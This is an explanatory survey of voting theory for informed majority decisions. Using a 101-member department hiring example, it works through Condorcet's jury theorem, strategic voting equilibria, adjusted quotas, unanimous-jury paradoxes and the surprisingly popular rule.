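# Voting mechanisms for informed majority decisions: guarantees, complexity and trust

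## The group, the hidden fact and the decision to aim for

An informed majority decision is the choice that more than half of a group would prefer if all its members knew the relevant facts. Groups often have to choose without knowing them. A board votes on an acquisition before anyone can tell whether it will be profitable, and a community votes on restrictions before anyone knows how dangerous a virus is. Each member has some information, usually partial and unreliable, and some members have a stake in one outcome regardless of the facts. Game theorists, political scientists and computer scientists study which voting procedures still lead such a group to the informed majority decision.

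The subject began with a theorem about majorities that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It took its modern form in the 1990s, when researchers began to ask whether Condorcet's voters have any reason to vote as the theorem assumes. More recent work goes beyond the ordinary ballot and studies a questionnaire in which voters predict one another's answers, and a public poll held before the binding vote.

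### A department of 101

Suppose a university department of 101 people must accept or reject a candidate for a post. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) uses a faculty vote of this kind as its running example, and the proportions below come from a 20-voter case in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025). The *state* is H if the candidate is a good hire, so that accepting (A) is right, and L if the candidate is a poor one, so that rejecting (R) is right. Nobody will observe the state until long after the vote. Everyone has read the same CV and, based on it, gives H a probability of 0.6, the *prior*. Each member then interviews the candidate alone and forms a private impression, the *signal*, which is either favourable (h) or unfavourable (l).

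Interviews are noisy. Each member has a 0.8 chance of a favourable impression if the candidate is good, and a 0.6 chance if the candidate is poor, perhaps because people rehearse for interviews. So h is evidence for H because it is more likely in that state, but the signals are *biased* because h is the more common signal in both states. About 81 of the 101 members should be favourably impressed by a good candidate and about 61 by a poor one, so a show of hands on impressions would favour the candidate either way. The states can be told apart by whether the count is nearer to 81 or 61, while whether it passes 51 is almost irrelevant.

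Members also differ in what they want. Friendly members want A in both states, for example because the candidate works in their subfield and would be an ally. Unfriendly members want R in both. These two types are the *predetermined* voters. *Contingent* members want to hire a good candidate and turn down a poor one.

| Type | Members | Wants in H | Wants in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25 | A | A |
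| Unfriendly | 30 | R | R |
| Contingent | 46 | A | R |
| Total | 101 | 71 for A, 30 for R | 25 for A, 76 for R |

A majority takes 51 votes, so the informed majority decision is A in H, where 71 members want it, and R in L, where 76 want it. The contingent members make up less than half of the department, but the right decision matches their wishes in both states because neither predetermined camp has 51 votes without them.

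If 26 people moved from the contingent group to the friendly camp, the camp would have 51 members and A would be the right decision regardless of the candidate's quality. An ordinary majority ballot would choose A, because friendly members vote for it whatever they learn. Most of the theory excludes this case by assuming that each camp makes up less than half of the group. Traditional voting theory, where all voters already know which alternative they prefer, is the special case with no contingent voters.

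Schoenebeck and Tao call the goal the "majority wish". It is also called full information equivalence, a term from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (1997). Their condition is that the winner would not change if all private information became common knowledge. In a small group, having all the private information is slightly different from knowing the state. Someone who saw all 101 impressions and reasoned about them perfectly would still misjudge the candidate slightly more than 1% of the time, and no procedure that relies on the members' impressions can do better. As the group grows, this chance of error goes to zero and the two goals coincide.

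The *accuracy* of a procedure is the probability that it yields the informed majority decision. When neither camp has a majority, this is

accuracy = P(H) × P(A wins in H) + P(L) × P(R wins in L).

Accepting every candidate without hearing them would score 0.6 in the department. In *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023) call this score fidelity and use "accuracy" for the probability of discovering the true state. Separate terms may be useful because the department with 51 friendly members always reaches its informed majority decision but learns nothing about the candidate.

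### What one impression is worth

A contingent member who has just finished the interview should revise the prior by Bayes' rule, which weights each state by how probable it made the signal:

P(H after h) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.48 / 0.72 = 2/3

P(H after l) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.28 = 3/7

A favourable impression raises the belief from 0.60 to 0.67, while an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.43. The effects differ in size because the signals are biased. Signal h is only 4/3 times as likely in H as in L, whereas l is twice as likely in L as in H, so one unfavourable impression outweighs two favourable ones. At least 71 of the 101 impressions would have to be favourable for the candidate to be more likely good than not. Such a threshold for choosing A is called a *cut-off*, and with biased signals it can be far from half the impressions.

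The literature often refers to two ways of voting. *Informative voting* means voting A on signal h and R on signal l. *Sincere voting* means voting for the alternative one would choose if deciding alone with the information one has. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, both lead a contingent member of the department to vote the same way, because the probability that A is better is above one half after h (2/3) and below one half after l (3/7).

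With a stronger CV, sincere votes would no longer reflect what members learned from the interviews. If the prior were 0.75, a member with an unfavourable impression would still think the candidate good with probability 0.6 and would sincerely vote A. Every contingent member would then vote A on either signal. Unequal stakes can have the same effect. In an example from the 2023 paper by Han and colleagues, the two states are equally likely and signals are right four times in five. The voters value a correct acceptance at 5, a correct rejection at 2, a mistaken acceptance at 1 and a mistaken rejection at 0. After an unfavourable signal, accepting is still worth 1.8 on average and rejecting 1.6, so a sincere voter accepts on either signal.

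### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. If one of two alternatives is correct and each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, greater than one half, then the probability that the majority picks it rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. The limit is 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half. When p is below one half, the same law implies that the majority of a large group is almost surely wrong.

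Applying the theorem to real voters requires assuming that they vote honestly and that each is more often right than wrong.

Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that most proofs of the theorem had assumed sincere voting without saying so, and that such voting need not be rational even when everyone in the group wants the correct answer. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that Condorcet's voters also form their judgements in isolation, with no strategy and no discussion before the vote.

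In the department, a member's impression matches the state with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. This is above one half, but it is an average of 0.8 in H and 0.4 in L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes general competence, which is the average, from competence given particular facts. The department needs the second kind because the candidate's quality influences every member's impression, so the impressions are independent only given the state. The theorem then requires competence above one half in each state separately. The department fails that requirement in L, where it would usually hire the poor candidate if its contingent members voted on their impressions.

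Even independence given the state is a strong assumption. A glowing but false reference letter misleads everyone who reads it, however many readers there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues for this sort of reason that a group's reliability can plausibly grow with its size, but that infallibility in the limit is not credible. The newer procedures also assume this independence, so a proof that their accuracy approaches 1 should be read with the same caution.

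### Voters who think about the outcome

Now suppose that members choose their votes with the result in mind. A member's *strategy* specifies how they vote after each signal, possibly with some randomness. In the simplest version of the model, each member values an outcome at 1 if it is the one they want in the actual state and at 0 otherwise, so a contingent member's expected value equals the accuracy of the procedure. A set of strategies, one for each member, is a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium* if no member can raise their own expected value by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs.

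In a large electorate this condition rules out very little. Suppose all 101 members vote A whatever their impressions, including the 30 who want a rejection. If one member switched, A would still win with 100 votes, so this is an equilibrium, although its accuracy is 0.6 and the interviews have no effect on the votes. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) uses a case of this kind to motivate the study of coalitions. If the 30 unfriendly members switched to R and the 46 contingent ones voted on their impressions, all 76 would be better off, because A would still win almost every time the candidate was good and R would win some of the time the candidate was poor.

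In a smaller example from Han and colleagues (2023), the gain to the group is less obvious. Of three voters, the friendly one always votes A, the unfriendly one always votes R, and the contingent one follows the signal. None of them can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the two states are equally likely and that signals are right 80 per cent of the time in each. The friendly and unfriendly votes cancel out, so the contingent voter decides the outcome and is right 80 per cent of the time. If all three followed their signals, the majority would be right 89.6 per cent of the time. The contingent voter would gain, and the other two would lose nothing, since A would still win half the time overall.

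For these reasons, the literature on large votes examines deviations by groups. A *strong equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no group can deviate in a way that leaves none of its members worse off and at least one better off. An *approximate strong equilibrium* allows such deviations as long as no member gains more than a tolerance ε. The condition is stricter for smaller ε, and at ε = 0 it is the same as strong equilibrium.

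The tolerance is there because exact strong equilibria do not always exist. Han and colleagues prove this with a finely balanced electorate of N + 1 friendly voters, N unfriendly voters and two contingent ones. The argument is a cycle:

- At the start, one friendly voter follows the signal, as do both contingent voters, so three signals settle the matter.
- The friendly voter does better by always voting A. A then wins if either contingent voter receives h.
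- The contingent voters, who in this example value a correct rejection slightly above a correct acceptance, reply by having one of their number always vote R. A single signal now decides.
- One signal is a poor basis for a decision, and the friendly voter and both contingent voters all gain by going back to the start.

Any other set of strategies also gives some group of voters a reason to change theirs, so no exact equilibrium exists. But as the number of voters grows with the proportion of each type fixed, approximate equilibria always exist, with an ε that shrinks towards zero.

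Groups in this theory make their plans before anyone receives a signal. Han and colleagues have in mind settings where people cannot confer after receiving their signals, because time is short, the rules forbid it, or some preferences are awkward to discuss. Resistance to groups of every size is still a strict standard, since 76 colleagues would hardly agree on a joint voting plan without someone revealing it. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies a milder standard, in which no group of at most k members has an incentive to deviate.

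### What to ask of a procedure

The obvious test of a procedure is its accuracy. It should reach A in H and R in L with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows and, preferably, is already high at the group's actual size. This should hold when members vote in their own interest, so accuracy is assessed in equilibrium.

An accurate equilibrium is of little use if voters can't find it. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han and colleagues ask for equilibria in which votes are deterministic, people with the same preferences follow the same strategy, and the strategy is easy to compute. Deterministic votes matter because few real voters randomise. Shared strategies matter because, if identical people must act differently, nothing determines who should do what. How much members must know also matters, since the basic model assumes that all 101 members know the prior, the signal probabilities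 and the size of each camp.

Ticking A or R on a ballot takes almost no effort. On Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire, contingent voters must also predict what percentage of their colleagues will give a favourable answer. Schoenebeck and Tao designed the wording for people with no mathematical background. Han and colleagues object that such a report requires, in principle, unlimited precision, though a rounded percentage would presumably be enough for a department.

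The last test is whether people will accept the result. Both the 30 unfriendly members and the 25 friendly ones will sometimes lose under a rule that is harder to follow than a show of hands. Han and colleagues suspect that voters may not trust a mechanism as elaborate as the questionnaire. This is a conjecture about people's attitudes, so testing it requires surveys and experiments.

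## Whether a single majority ballot is enough

An ordinary majority vote does badly in the department of 101. Its 46 contingent members vote A after a favourable impression and R after an unfavourable one, whether they vote informatively or sincerely. With the 25 friendly votes added, a good candidate can expect about 62 votes and a poor one about 53, both above the required 51. Calculated from the exact binomial probabilities, A wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time in state H, but R wins only 26 per cent of the time in L. The accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9999 + 0.4 × 0.262, or about 0.70, compared with 0.60 for accepting everyone.

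Adding voters makes the result less accurate. In a department of 1,010 with the same proportions, the totals would cluster more tightly around their averages, so a poor candidate would almost always win a majority, and the accuracy would drop to about 0.61.

The bias in the impressions is only part of the cause. If five friendly members became unfriendly, leaving camps of 20 and 35, a good candidate could expect about 57 votes and a poor one about 48. These averages lie on either side of half the votes, and the same ballot would have an accuracy of 0.91. In a large group, the expected share of votes for A needs to be above the quota in H and below it in L. In *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han and colleagues call the smaller of these two margins the excess expected vote share. Accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows if this margin stays above some fixed positive value, or if it shrinks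 more slowly than one over the square root of the number of voters.

### What a tied vote reveals

One member's vote changes the outcome only if the other 100 members split 50 to 50. In that event the member is *pivotal*. If everyone else in the department votes as described, a tie means that 25 of the other 45 contingent members had a favourable impression and 20 had an unfavourable one. For a member who was also favourably impressed, the total is 26 against 20. The odds that the candidate is good are then

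(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.8 / 0.6)²⁶ × (0.2 / 0.4)²⁰ ≈ 0.0025,

or about 1 to 400. The interview alone had given odds of 2 to 1 in the candidate's favour.

A member who considers only these ties should vote R after either impression. If the candidate is good, a tie happens about once in 8,000 votes, so voting R does almost no harm. If the candidate is poor, a tie happens about one time in ten. If a single member always voted R, accuracy would rise from 0.705 to 0.728.

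But if all 46 contingent members drew the same conclusion, A would receive only the 25 friendly votes and the accuracy would fall to 0.4. A tie would also no longer be evidence of their impressions. Each member's best vote depends on how the others vote, so the question is which combinations of strategies are stable.

Austen-Smith and Banks applied this reasoning to Condorcet's theorem and concluded that the claim that majorities do better than individuals still lacked a satisfactory basis in rational choice. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han and colleagues credit them with an example about a restrictive pandemic policy, which everyone wants if the virus is dangerous (H) and nobody wants if it is not (L). A voter receives signal h with probability 0.9 in H and 0.6 in L. Suppose the states are equally likely and a committee of 11 votes informatively. If the other ten members are tied,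 the odds of H are (0.9 × 0.1)⁵ to (0.6 × 0.4)⁵, or about 0.007. An h signal for the eleventh member multiplies these odds by 1.5, which leaves the probability of H at about 1 per cent. Even in a committee of three, a voter with signal h who assumes a tie should give H a probability of only 0.36 and vote against the policy (R).

Laslier and Weibull (2006) proved a slightly more general version of the result in *Committee decisions*. Their committee members agree on the right decision in each state but may differ in their priors and in how bad they consider each mistake. Each signal is right more than half the time, with one probability in H and another in L. If these probabilities differ even slightly, there is a committee size beyond which sincere voting under simple majority is no longer a Nash equilibrium. Equal reliability is the exception, because a tie among the others then gives no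 information about the state, and each voter can rely on their own signal.

### Which equilibrium to ask for

Informative voting can lead to good decisions even when it is not an equilibrium. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* has an example in which landlords vote on a housing tax. All of them want to accept it if it would raise rents (H) and to reject it otherwise (L). Each landlord receives signal h with probability 0.9 in H and 0.4 in L. If they all vote on their signals, about 90 per cent vote to accept in H and 40 per cent in L, so a large electorate almost always decides correctly. With 101 landlords and equally likely states, the accuracy is 0.99.

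This is still not a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. A tie is exactly as strong a sign of L as in the pandemic example, because 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4. A landlord who expects the others to follow their signals therefore does best by always voting R. But this raises the accuracy by only about 0.002 with 101 voters, and by less than one part in a hundred billion with 1,001.

The profile is nevertheless an approximate strong equilibrium. Every landlord already gets the preferred outcome almost every time, so no group, however large, can gain much by changing its votes. If everyone instead votes A regardless of their signals, the profile is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium but not an approximate strong one, as in the department.

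An analyst who insisted on Bayes–Nash equilibrium would therefore reject a nearly perfect way of voting and accept one that ignores all the information. That seems wrong for a large electorate, where hardly anyone would work out an advantage of one part in a hundred billion. The case is less clear for a committee such as the department, where one member can improve accuracy by more than two percentage points, which is a reason to consider individual deviations too. A procedure that passes both tests is safer than one that passes only one, and some of the repairs below pass both.

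### When voters strategise well

The first general positive result came from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1997 paper. In their model, both the state and the voters' preferences vary continuously. In equilibrium, voters who lean strongly towards one alternative always vote for it, while those between two cut-offs follow their signals. In a large electorate, these cut-offs adjust so that the winner is almost always the informed majority decision. The three groups resemble the friendly, unfriendly and contingent members of the department, but Han and colleagues point out that a voter in the 1997 model who always votes A may still prefer R in some states, and always votes A because this helps the vote as a whole use the information well.

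The cut-offs are difficult to find. According to Han and colleagues, constructing the equilibrium requires a complicated Riemann integral. A voter near a cut-off would have to know the distribution of everyone's preferences, solve the model, and trust that the others had solved it too.

*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* has a simpler model, with the three types of voter used here, and a stronger conclusion. Han and colleagues consider sequences of growing electorates in which friendly members always vote A and unfriendly members always vote R. They prove that the following two properties go together:

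- the accuracy approaches 1;
- the strategies form an approximate strong equilibrium, with a tolerance ε that shrinks to zero.

They also prove that contingent voters always have some strategy with both properties. So if a large group settles on strategies that no coalition wants to change, it will almost always reach the informed majority decision. Earlier work had shown that good equilibria exist, and this result also rules out bad strong equilibria.

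Suppose first that accuracy is close to 1. Contingent members then have almost nothing to gain, since their expected value equals the accuracy in the simplest version of the model. Friendly and unfriendly members cannot usefully form a coalition, because any substantial gain for one group is a loss for the other. Neither group can achieve anything alone, because its members already vote for the alternative they want. A coalition of friendly and contingent members also fails, because the friendly members would gain noticeably only if A won much more often in L, which would make the contingent members worse off.

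For the other direction, suppose accuracy stays clearly below 1 however large the group becomes. Then all contingent members can switch together to the strategy known to work. Their gain does not shrink as the group grows, so the original strategies were not an approximate strong equilibrium with a tolerance that shrinks to zero.

When voters value outcomes between 0 and 1, Han and colleagues bound the tolerance at four times the probability of error. At an accuracy of 0.999, no coalition can gain a member more than 0.004 without making another member worse off. At an accuracy of 0.9, the bound is 0.4, a large gain on this scale. The theorem's guarantee is therefore strong for big electorates but rather weak for a department of 101.

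Han and colleagues extend both results to several states and several signals, provided that higher states make higher signals more likely. The extension also requires that no voter becomes less favourable to A as the state rises. If some contingent voters want the opposite of what the others want, such an equilibrium may not exist unless the larger group is large enough.

### Why simple strategies fail

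Even if a good strategy always exists, it may not be as simple as "follow your signal". Han and colleagues prove that when all voters are contingent and signals are biased, no pure symmetric strategy is an approximate strong equilibrium with a vanishing tolerance. A strategy is *pure* if nobody randomises, and *symmetric* if voters with the same preferences follow the same strategy.

The proof is short because there are only four such strategies. With the department's signals (h with probability 0.8 in H and 0.6 in L) and no predetermined voters, the expected votes for A are as follows.

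| Strategy of every voter | Share for A in H | Share for A in L | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always vote A | 100% | 100% | A in both states |
| Always vote R | 0% | 0% | R in both states |
| Follow the signal | 80% | 60% | A in both states |
| Vote against the signal | 20% | 40% | R in both states |

In each row, both shares are on the same side of one half. By the law of large numbers, the same alternative then wins almost every time in either state, so accuracy tends to the prior probability of H or of L, not to 1. Since an approximate strong equilibrium requires accuracy tending to 1, none of the four is one. The same argument applies to any numbers that make one signal more common in both states. If that signal is h, following signals produces a majority for A in either state, and voting against them produces a majority for R. If it is l, A and R are exchanged.

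The result does not extend to every group with predetermined voters. With 20 friendly and 35 unfriendly members, the surplus of unfriendly votes happens to offset the bias, and following signals works. With the actual 25 and 30, the surplus is too small, and all four strategies fail again. Members could hardly tell which case applies without knowing the size of both camps.

Sincere voting does not solve the problem. It is a pure strategy, so when all voters have the same preferences and therefore use the same strategy, it reduces to one of the four rows, except in knife-edge cases where a voter is indifferent. More generally, Han and colleagues show that the accuracy of sincere voting approaches 1 only if sincere voting is an approximate strong equilibrium with a tolerance that approaches zero, so sincere voters do as well as strategic ones only under that condition.

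### Randomising, or dividing up the roles

Contingent members can make a simple majority work by randomising. In the department, suppose those with an unfavourable impression vote R, and those with a favourable one vote A with probability b and R otherwise. The expected number of votes for A is then 25 + 36.8b in H and 25 + 27.6b in L. This is more than half of the 101 votes in H if b is above 0.69, and less than half in L if b is below 0.92.

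This is a case of the general construction that Han and colleagues use to prove that a good strategy exists. Contingent voters start from the probability of voting A that would produce a tie on average if they ignored their signals. In the department this is 25.5/46, or about 0.55. They raise it after h and lower it after l. The vote comes out right in both states if the increase is between a quarter and two thirds of the decrease. If they lower the probability from 0.55 to zero after l, the probability after h can be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.92.

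With b = 0.8, A wins 89 per cent of the time in H and R wins 84 per cent of the time in L, for an accuracy of 0.87. In the department of 1,010, the same strategy would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The best value of b for the department of 101 is about 0.824, which gives an accuracy of 0.875. At this value, a member with a favourable impression who assumes a tie finds both states equally likely and has no reason to prefer either vote, while a member with an unfavourable impression prefers R. So this strategy is also a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

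Han and colleagues doubt that real voters would behave like this, because even voters who see that they should shift some votes to R may choose different probabilities and so miss the target. Their objection is a little too strong, because the expected result depends only on the average probability. If half of the contingent members chose 0.65 and the other half 0.95, the department would do about as well as if all of them chose 0.8. But the members would still have to know roughly where the average should lie, which depends on the signals and the size of both camps.

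A more natural way to randomise would be for each voter to vote A with a probability equal to their own belief in H. Han and colleagues calculate that this succeeds when the states are equally likely and h has a probability of 0.9 in H and 0.7 in L. On average, A then gets 53 per cent of the votes in H and 47 per cent in L. The method fails if the prior strongly favours one state. It does so in the department, where beliefs are 2/3 after a favourable impression and 3/7 after an unfavourable one. A would receive about 53.5 votes in H and 51.3 in L, so a poor candidate would still get the job more often than not.

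Members who dislike randomising can divide up the roles. If nine of the 46 contingent members always vote R and the other 37 follow their impressions, the accuracy is about 0.92. This is higher than with randomising because it ignores only nine members' impressions, whereas randomising adds noise to every favourable vote.

This arrangement is also a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Assuming a tie, the 37 do best by following their impressions, and the nine do best by sticking to R. However, someone has to decide who the nine are, and there are about 1.1 billion ways to choose them. A chair could name nine people, but they would have to go through an interview and then ignore it.

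### Moving the quota

A group can let its members vote as they already do and change the number of votes that A needs. In the department, the right quota is 58. The 25 friendly members vote A regardless, so A reaches 58 if at least 33 of the 46 contingent members have a favourable impression. Thirty-three is the smallest number at which the 46 impressions, combined with the prior, make a good candidate more likely than a poor one.

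| Procedure in the department | A wins in H | R wins in L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota 51, all contingent members follow impressions | >99.9% | 26% | 0.70 |
| Quota 51, A with probability 0.8 after h | 89% | 84% | 0.87 |
| Quota 51, A with probability 0.824 after h | 93% | 79% | 0.88 |
| Quota 51, nine contingent members always vote R | 95% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Quota 58, all contingent members follow impressions | 94% | 93% | 0.94 |

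The new quota also removes the incentive to vote against one's impression. A contingent member is now pivotal when exactly 57 others vote A, which means that 32 of the other 45 contingent members were favourably impressed. The candidate is then good with probability 0.71 if the member's own impression is favourable and 0.48 if it is unfavourable. Contingent members can therefore follow their impressions without thinking about strategy, since strategic reasoning would lead them to vote the same way.

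Costinot and Kartik (2005) generalize this observation in *On Optimal Voting Rules with Homogeneous Preferences*. In their model, a designer chooses a voting rule without knowing how sophisticated the voters are. Some may report their signals, others may reason about ties, and others may stop after a few steps of reasoning. If all voters have the same preferences, the same rule is best in every case.

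The designer can find the best rule for strategic voters by assuming that everyone votes informatively. There is a rule under which informative voting leads to the right decision for every possible set of signals. Strategic voters have no reason to depart from informative voting under this rule, since the group already makes the best use of all its signals. Under any other rule, some set of signals leads to a wrong decision with positive probability, whatever strategies the voters choose.

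The theorem covers correlated signals and voters with different expertise, although the best rule may then have to give some people more weight than others. It also covers people who reason only a few steps ahead, if the chain of reasoning starts from somebody who votes on their signal, but fails if it starts from somebody who votes at random. Costinot and Kartik find their conclusion reassuring because the evidence on how voters behave is mixed.

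The department's members want different things, so it does not satisfy the theorem's main condition. The argument still holds for the 46 contingent members because the predetermined votes are constant, and the designer can count the 25 friendly ones as already cast. The rule can't extract information from the 55 members who vote regardless of their impressions, so its accuracy stops at 0.94, compared with nearly 0.99 for someone who saw all 101 impressions.

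The designer also has to know how many members are friendly. A designer who mistook five friendly members for unfriendly ones would set the quota at 53, and the accuracy would be 0.79. The signal probabilities matter just as much. If poor candidates made a good impression 70 per cent of the time instead of 60, a quota of 58 would accept nearly half of them. The prior matters less, since raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 would lower the best quota by only two votes.

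Laslier and Weibull show that as a committee grows, the best quota, as a share of the votes, approaches a limit that depends only on the reliability of the signals. Priors and the relative severity of the two mistakes do not affect this limit, because in a large group a count even a few percentage points from the cut-off is overwhelming evidence. If signals are right with probability 0.8 in L and 0.7 in H, the limit is 44 per cent of the votes. With the department's signals and no predetermined voters, the same formula gives 71 per cent.

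A more basic objection is that a quota of 58 can override a simple majority. Suppose that the department has 55 friendly members and 46 unfriendly ones. A majority wants A in both states, but every candidate would fail to reach the quota. The same holds for any friendly majority of 51 to 57 if everyone else is unfriendly. A group of 44 unfriendly members could also block every candidate against the wishes of 57 contingent ones. The theorems of Han and colleagues allow quotas other than one half, but they use the same quota to define the right outcome. Under a 58-vote rule, A is right only if at least 58 informed members would want it. The theorems therefore can't justify such a rule to someone who wants to respect a simple majority.

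Adjusting the quota therefore works well for a body whose preferences are known and stable, such as a grants panel that meets monthly with the same members. In a divided department, friendly members would have good reason to argue for a lower quota and unfriendly members for a higher one, and both could call their preferred quota a correction for bias.

### The limits of a high quota

Requiring more votes for the riskier alternative does not always make a group less likely to choose it when it is wrong. The best-known example is the unanimous jury. A single juror can prevent a conviction, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that strategic voting can undermine the protection this seems to give innocent defendants.

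When a jury of 12 must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote matters only if the other 11 vote to convict. If each juror's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, then 11 signals of guilt outweigh one signal of innocence by about a million to one. So if the others vote on their signals, a juror whose own signal is innocence would still vote to convict. But if every juror voted to convict whatever their signal, the other 11 votes would carry no information, and the juror's own signal would matter again.

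In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors whose signal indicates innocence vote to convict about 81 per cent of the time. The jury then convicts 14 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 37 per cent of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough and jurors followed their signals, these rates would be 0.4 and 1.9 per cent.

In this example, adding jurors to a unanimous jury makes a wrongful conviction more likely. The probability is 12 per cent with six jurors and 14 per cent with 12, and it approaches 16 per cent in very large juries. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term Jury Paradox for the fact that this probability never goes to zero. According to Costinot and Kartik, Feddersen and Pesendorfer recommended a larger jury with a supermajority rule short of unanimity.

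The 1998 result depends on the details of the procedure. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model, and identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. This suggests some caution about applying the 1998 result to actual juries, which deliberate before they vote. The arithmetic applies more directly to a board that collects votes by email and gives every member a veto.

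### Rewarding an honest vote

Sincere voting may not be an equilibrium even under the best quota if voters weigh the two mistakes differently. Laslier and Weibull describe a committee of three with equally likely states, in which signals are right with probability 0.8 in L and 0.7 in H. Two members consider both mistakes equally bad, while the third considers a missed opportunity 2.05 times as bad as a wrong acceptance. Simple majority is the best rule for this committee, but the third member would vote A even after an unfavourable signal. Given that signal and a tie between the other two, H is about half as likely as L, so a weight of 2.05 is just enough to make A the better vote.

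Their remedy is a slightly randomised majority rule. After the vote, there is a small probability that one ballot drawn at random determines the decision, and otherwise the majority does. Because any ballot might decide alone, each voter has a reason to vote for the alternative that their own signal supports. In the committee of three, a 3.6 per cent chance of using a single ballot is enough to make everybody vote sincerely.

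As a committee grows, the probability of deciding by a single randomly drawn ballot can shrink towards zero while sincere voting remains an equilibrium. The chance that a given voter's ballot is drawn falls in inverse proportion to the number of voters, but the chance of a tie under sincere voting falls much faster. Laslier and Weibull (2013), in *An Incentive‐Compatible Condorcet Jury Theorem*, report that sincere voting is then the only equilibrium, and that the probability of a wrong decision goes to zero, as Condorcet claimed. Uniqueness makes this guarantee stronger than most, because it rules out equilibria in which everyone votes the same way regardless of their signals.

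The proof requires signals that are right more than half the time in each state, and the department's signals don't meet this condition. A tie is such strong evidence against the candidate that the rule would have to use a single random ballot more than 90 per cent of the time to get contingent members to follow a favourable impression. In a much larger department, a small probability of using a random ballot would be enough, but sincere votes there elect A in both states. The lottery would remove members' incentive to correct for the bias in their signals without removing the bias.

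A preference for voting honestly can have the same effect as the lottery. Laslier and Weibull show that if committee members slightly dislike voting against their own judgement, sincere voting becomes the only equilibrium in a large enough committee, because the strategic reason to vote otherwise weakens as a tie becomes less likely. Concern for reputation also works if the truth may later come out and the committee publishes individual votes, as the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank do. Sincere voting helps an ordinary ballot when signals are unbiased, but with signals like the department's, a simple majority hires the poor candidate more reliably the more members care about voting honestly.

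## Asking voters to predict one another and taking the median

A quota of 58 works well for the department, but to choose it the organiser has to know how many members are friendly and how often good and poor candidates make a favourable impression. In the standard model the members know all this, so a questionnaire can set the cut-off by asking contingent members to predict how their colleagues will answer. Schoenebeck and Tao call such a procedure "detail-free", because the organiser can run it without knowing the signal probabilities. They built theirs from two older ideas, a rule for settling factual questions and a theorem about medians.

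### The surprisingly popular rule

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people think it is Philadelphia, a large and historic city. A majority vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital therefore gives the wrong answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed the *surprisingly popular rule* in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Respondents answer the question and also predict what percentage of people will answer yes. The rule chooses the answer that is more common than respondents predicted on average. Those who believe Philadelphia is the capital expect almost everyone to agree with them, and those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so both groups predict many yes answers. The actual percentage of yes answers is lower than the average prediction, so the rule chooses "no", which is correct.

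Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence can fail as a remedy, though it seems simpler. Prelec and colleagues show why, using stylised versions of the Philadelphia question and of a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In these examples, the respondents share a prior, and each updates it correctly using one private piece of evidence.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
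|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes share if "yes" were true | 95% | 67% |
| Yes share if "no" were true | 67% | 17% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so no formula based only on votes and confidence can get both right. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that any pattern of votes and confidence is compatible with any possible answer being correct. Predictions supply the missing information because they depend on how people would have answered if the truth had been different.

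### Why the rule works with two states

Suppose for the moment that all 101 members of the department are contingent and answer honestly. A member who gives H a probability of p expects the share of favourable impressions to be

0.8 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p).

This is a weighted average of the shares in the two states. Nobody is certain of the state, so p is strictly between 0 and 1 and every prediction lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.8. After a favourable impression p is 2/3 and the prediction is 0.733. After an unfavourable one p is 3/7 and the prediction is 0.686. The four numbers are therefore in the order

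0.60 < 0.686 < 0.733 < 0.80.

In a large group, the actual share will be close to 0.80 if the candidate is good and close to 0.60 if the candidate is poor. Every prediction lies between these two values, so comparing the actual share with the average prediction shows whether the candidate is good or poor.

The bias in the signals doesn't matter here because the rule never compares the count with one half. The signals only need h to be more common in H than in L. The prior affects where in the gap the predictions fall, but they always stay within it. Members can have different priors, as long as they agree on the 0.8 and the 0.6.

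Prelec and colleagues point out that the rule also works if some people take a common shortcut, predicting the share for whichever state they think more likely and ignoring the other. In the department, members with a favourable impression would then predict 80 per cent and the others 60 per cent. If the candidate is good, the average prediction is 76 per cent, still below the actual 80. If the candidate is poor, it is 72 per cent, still above the actual 60.

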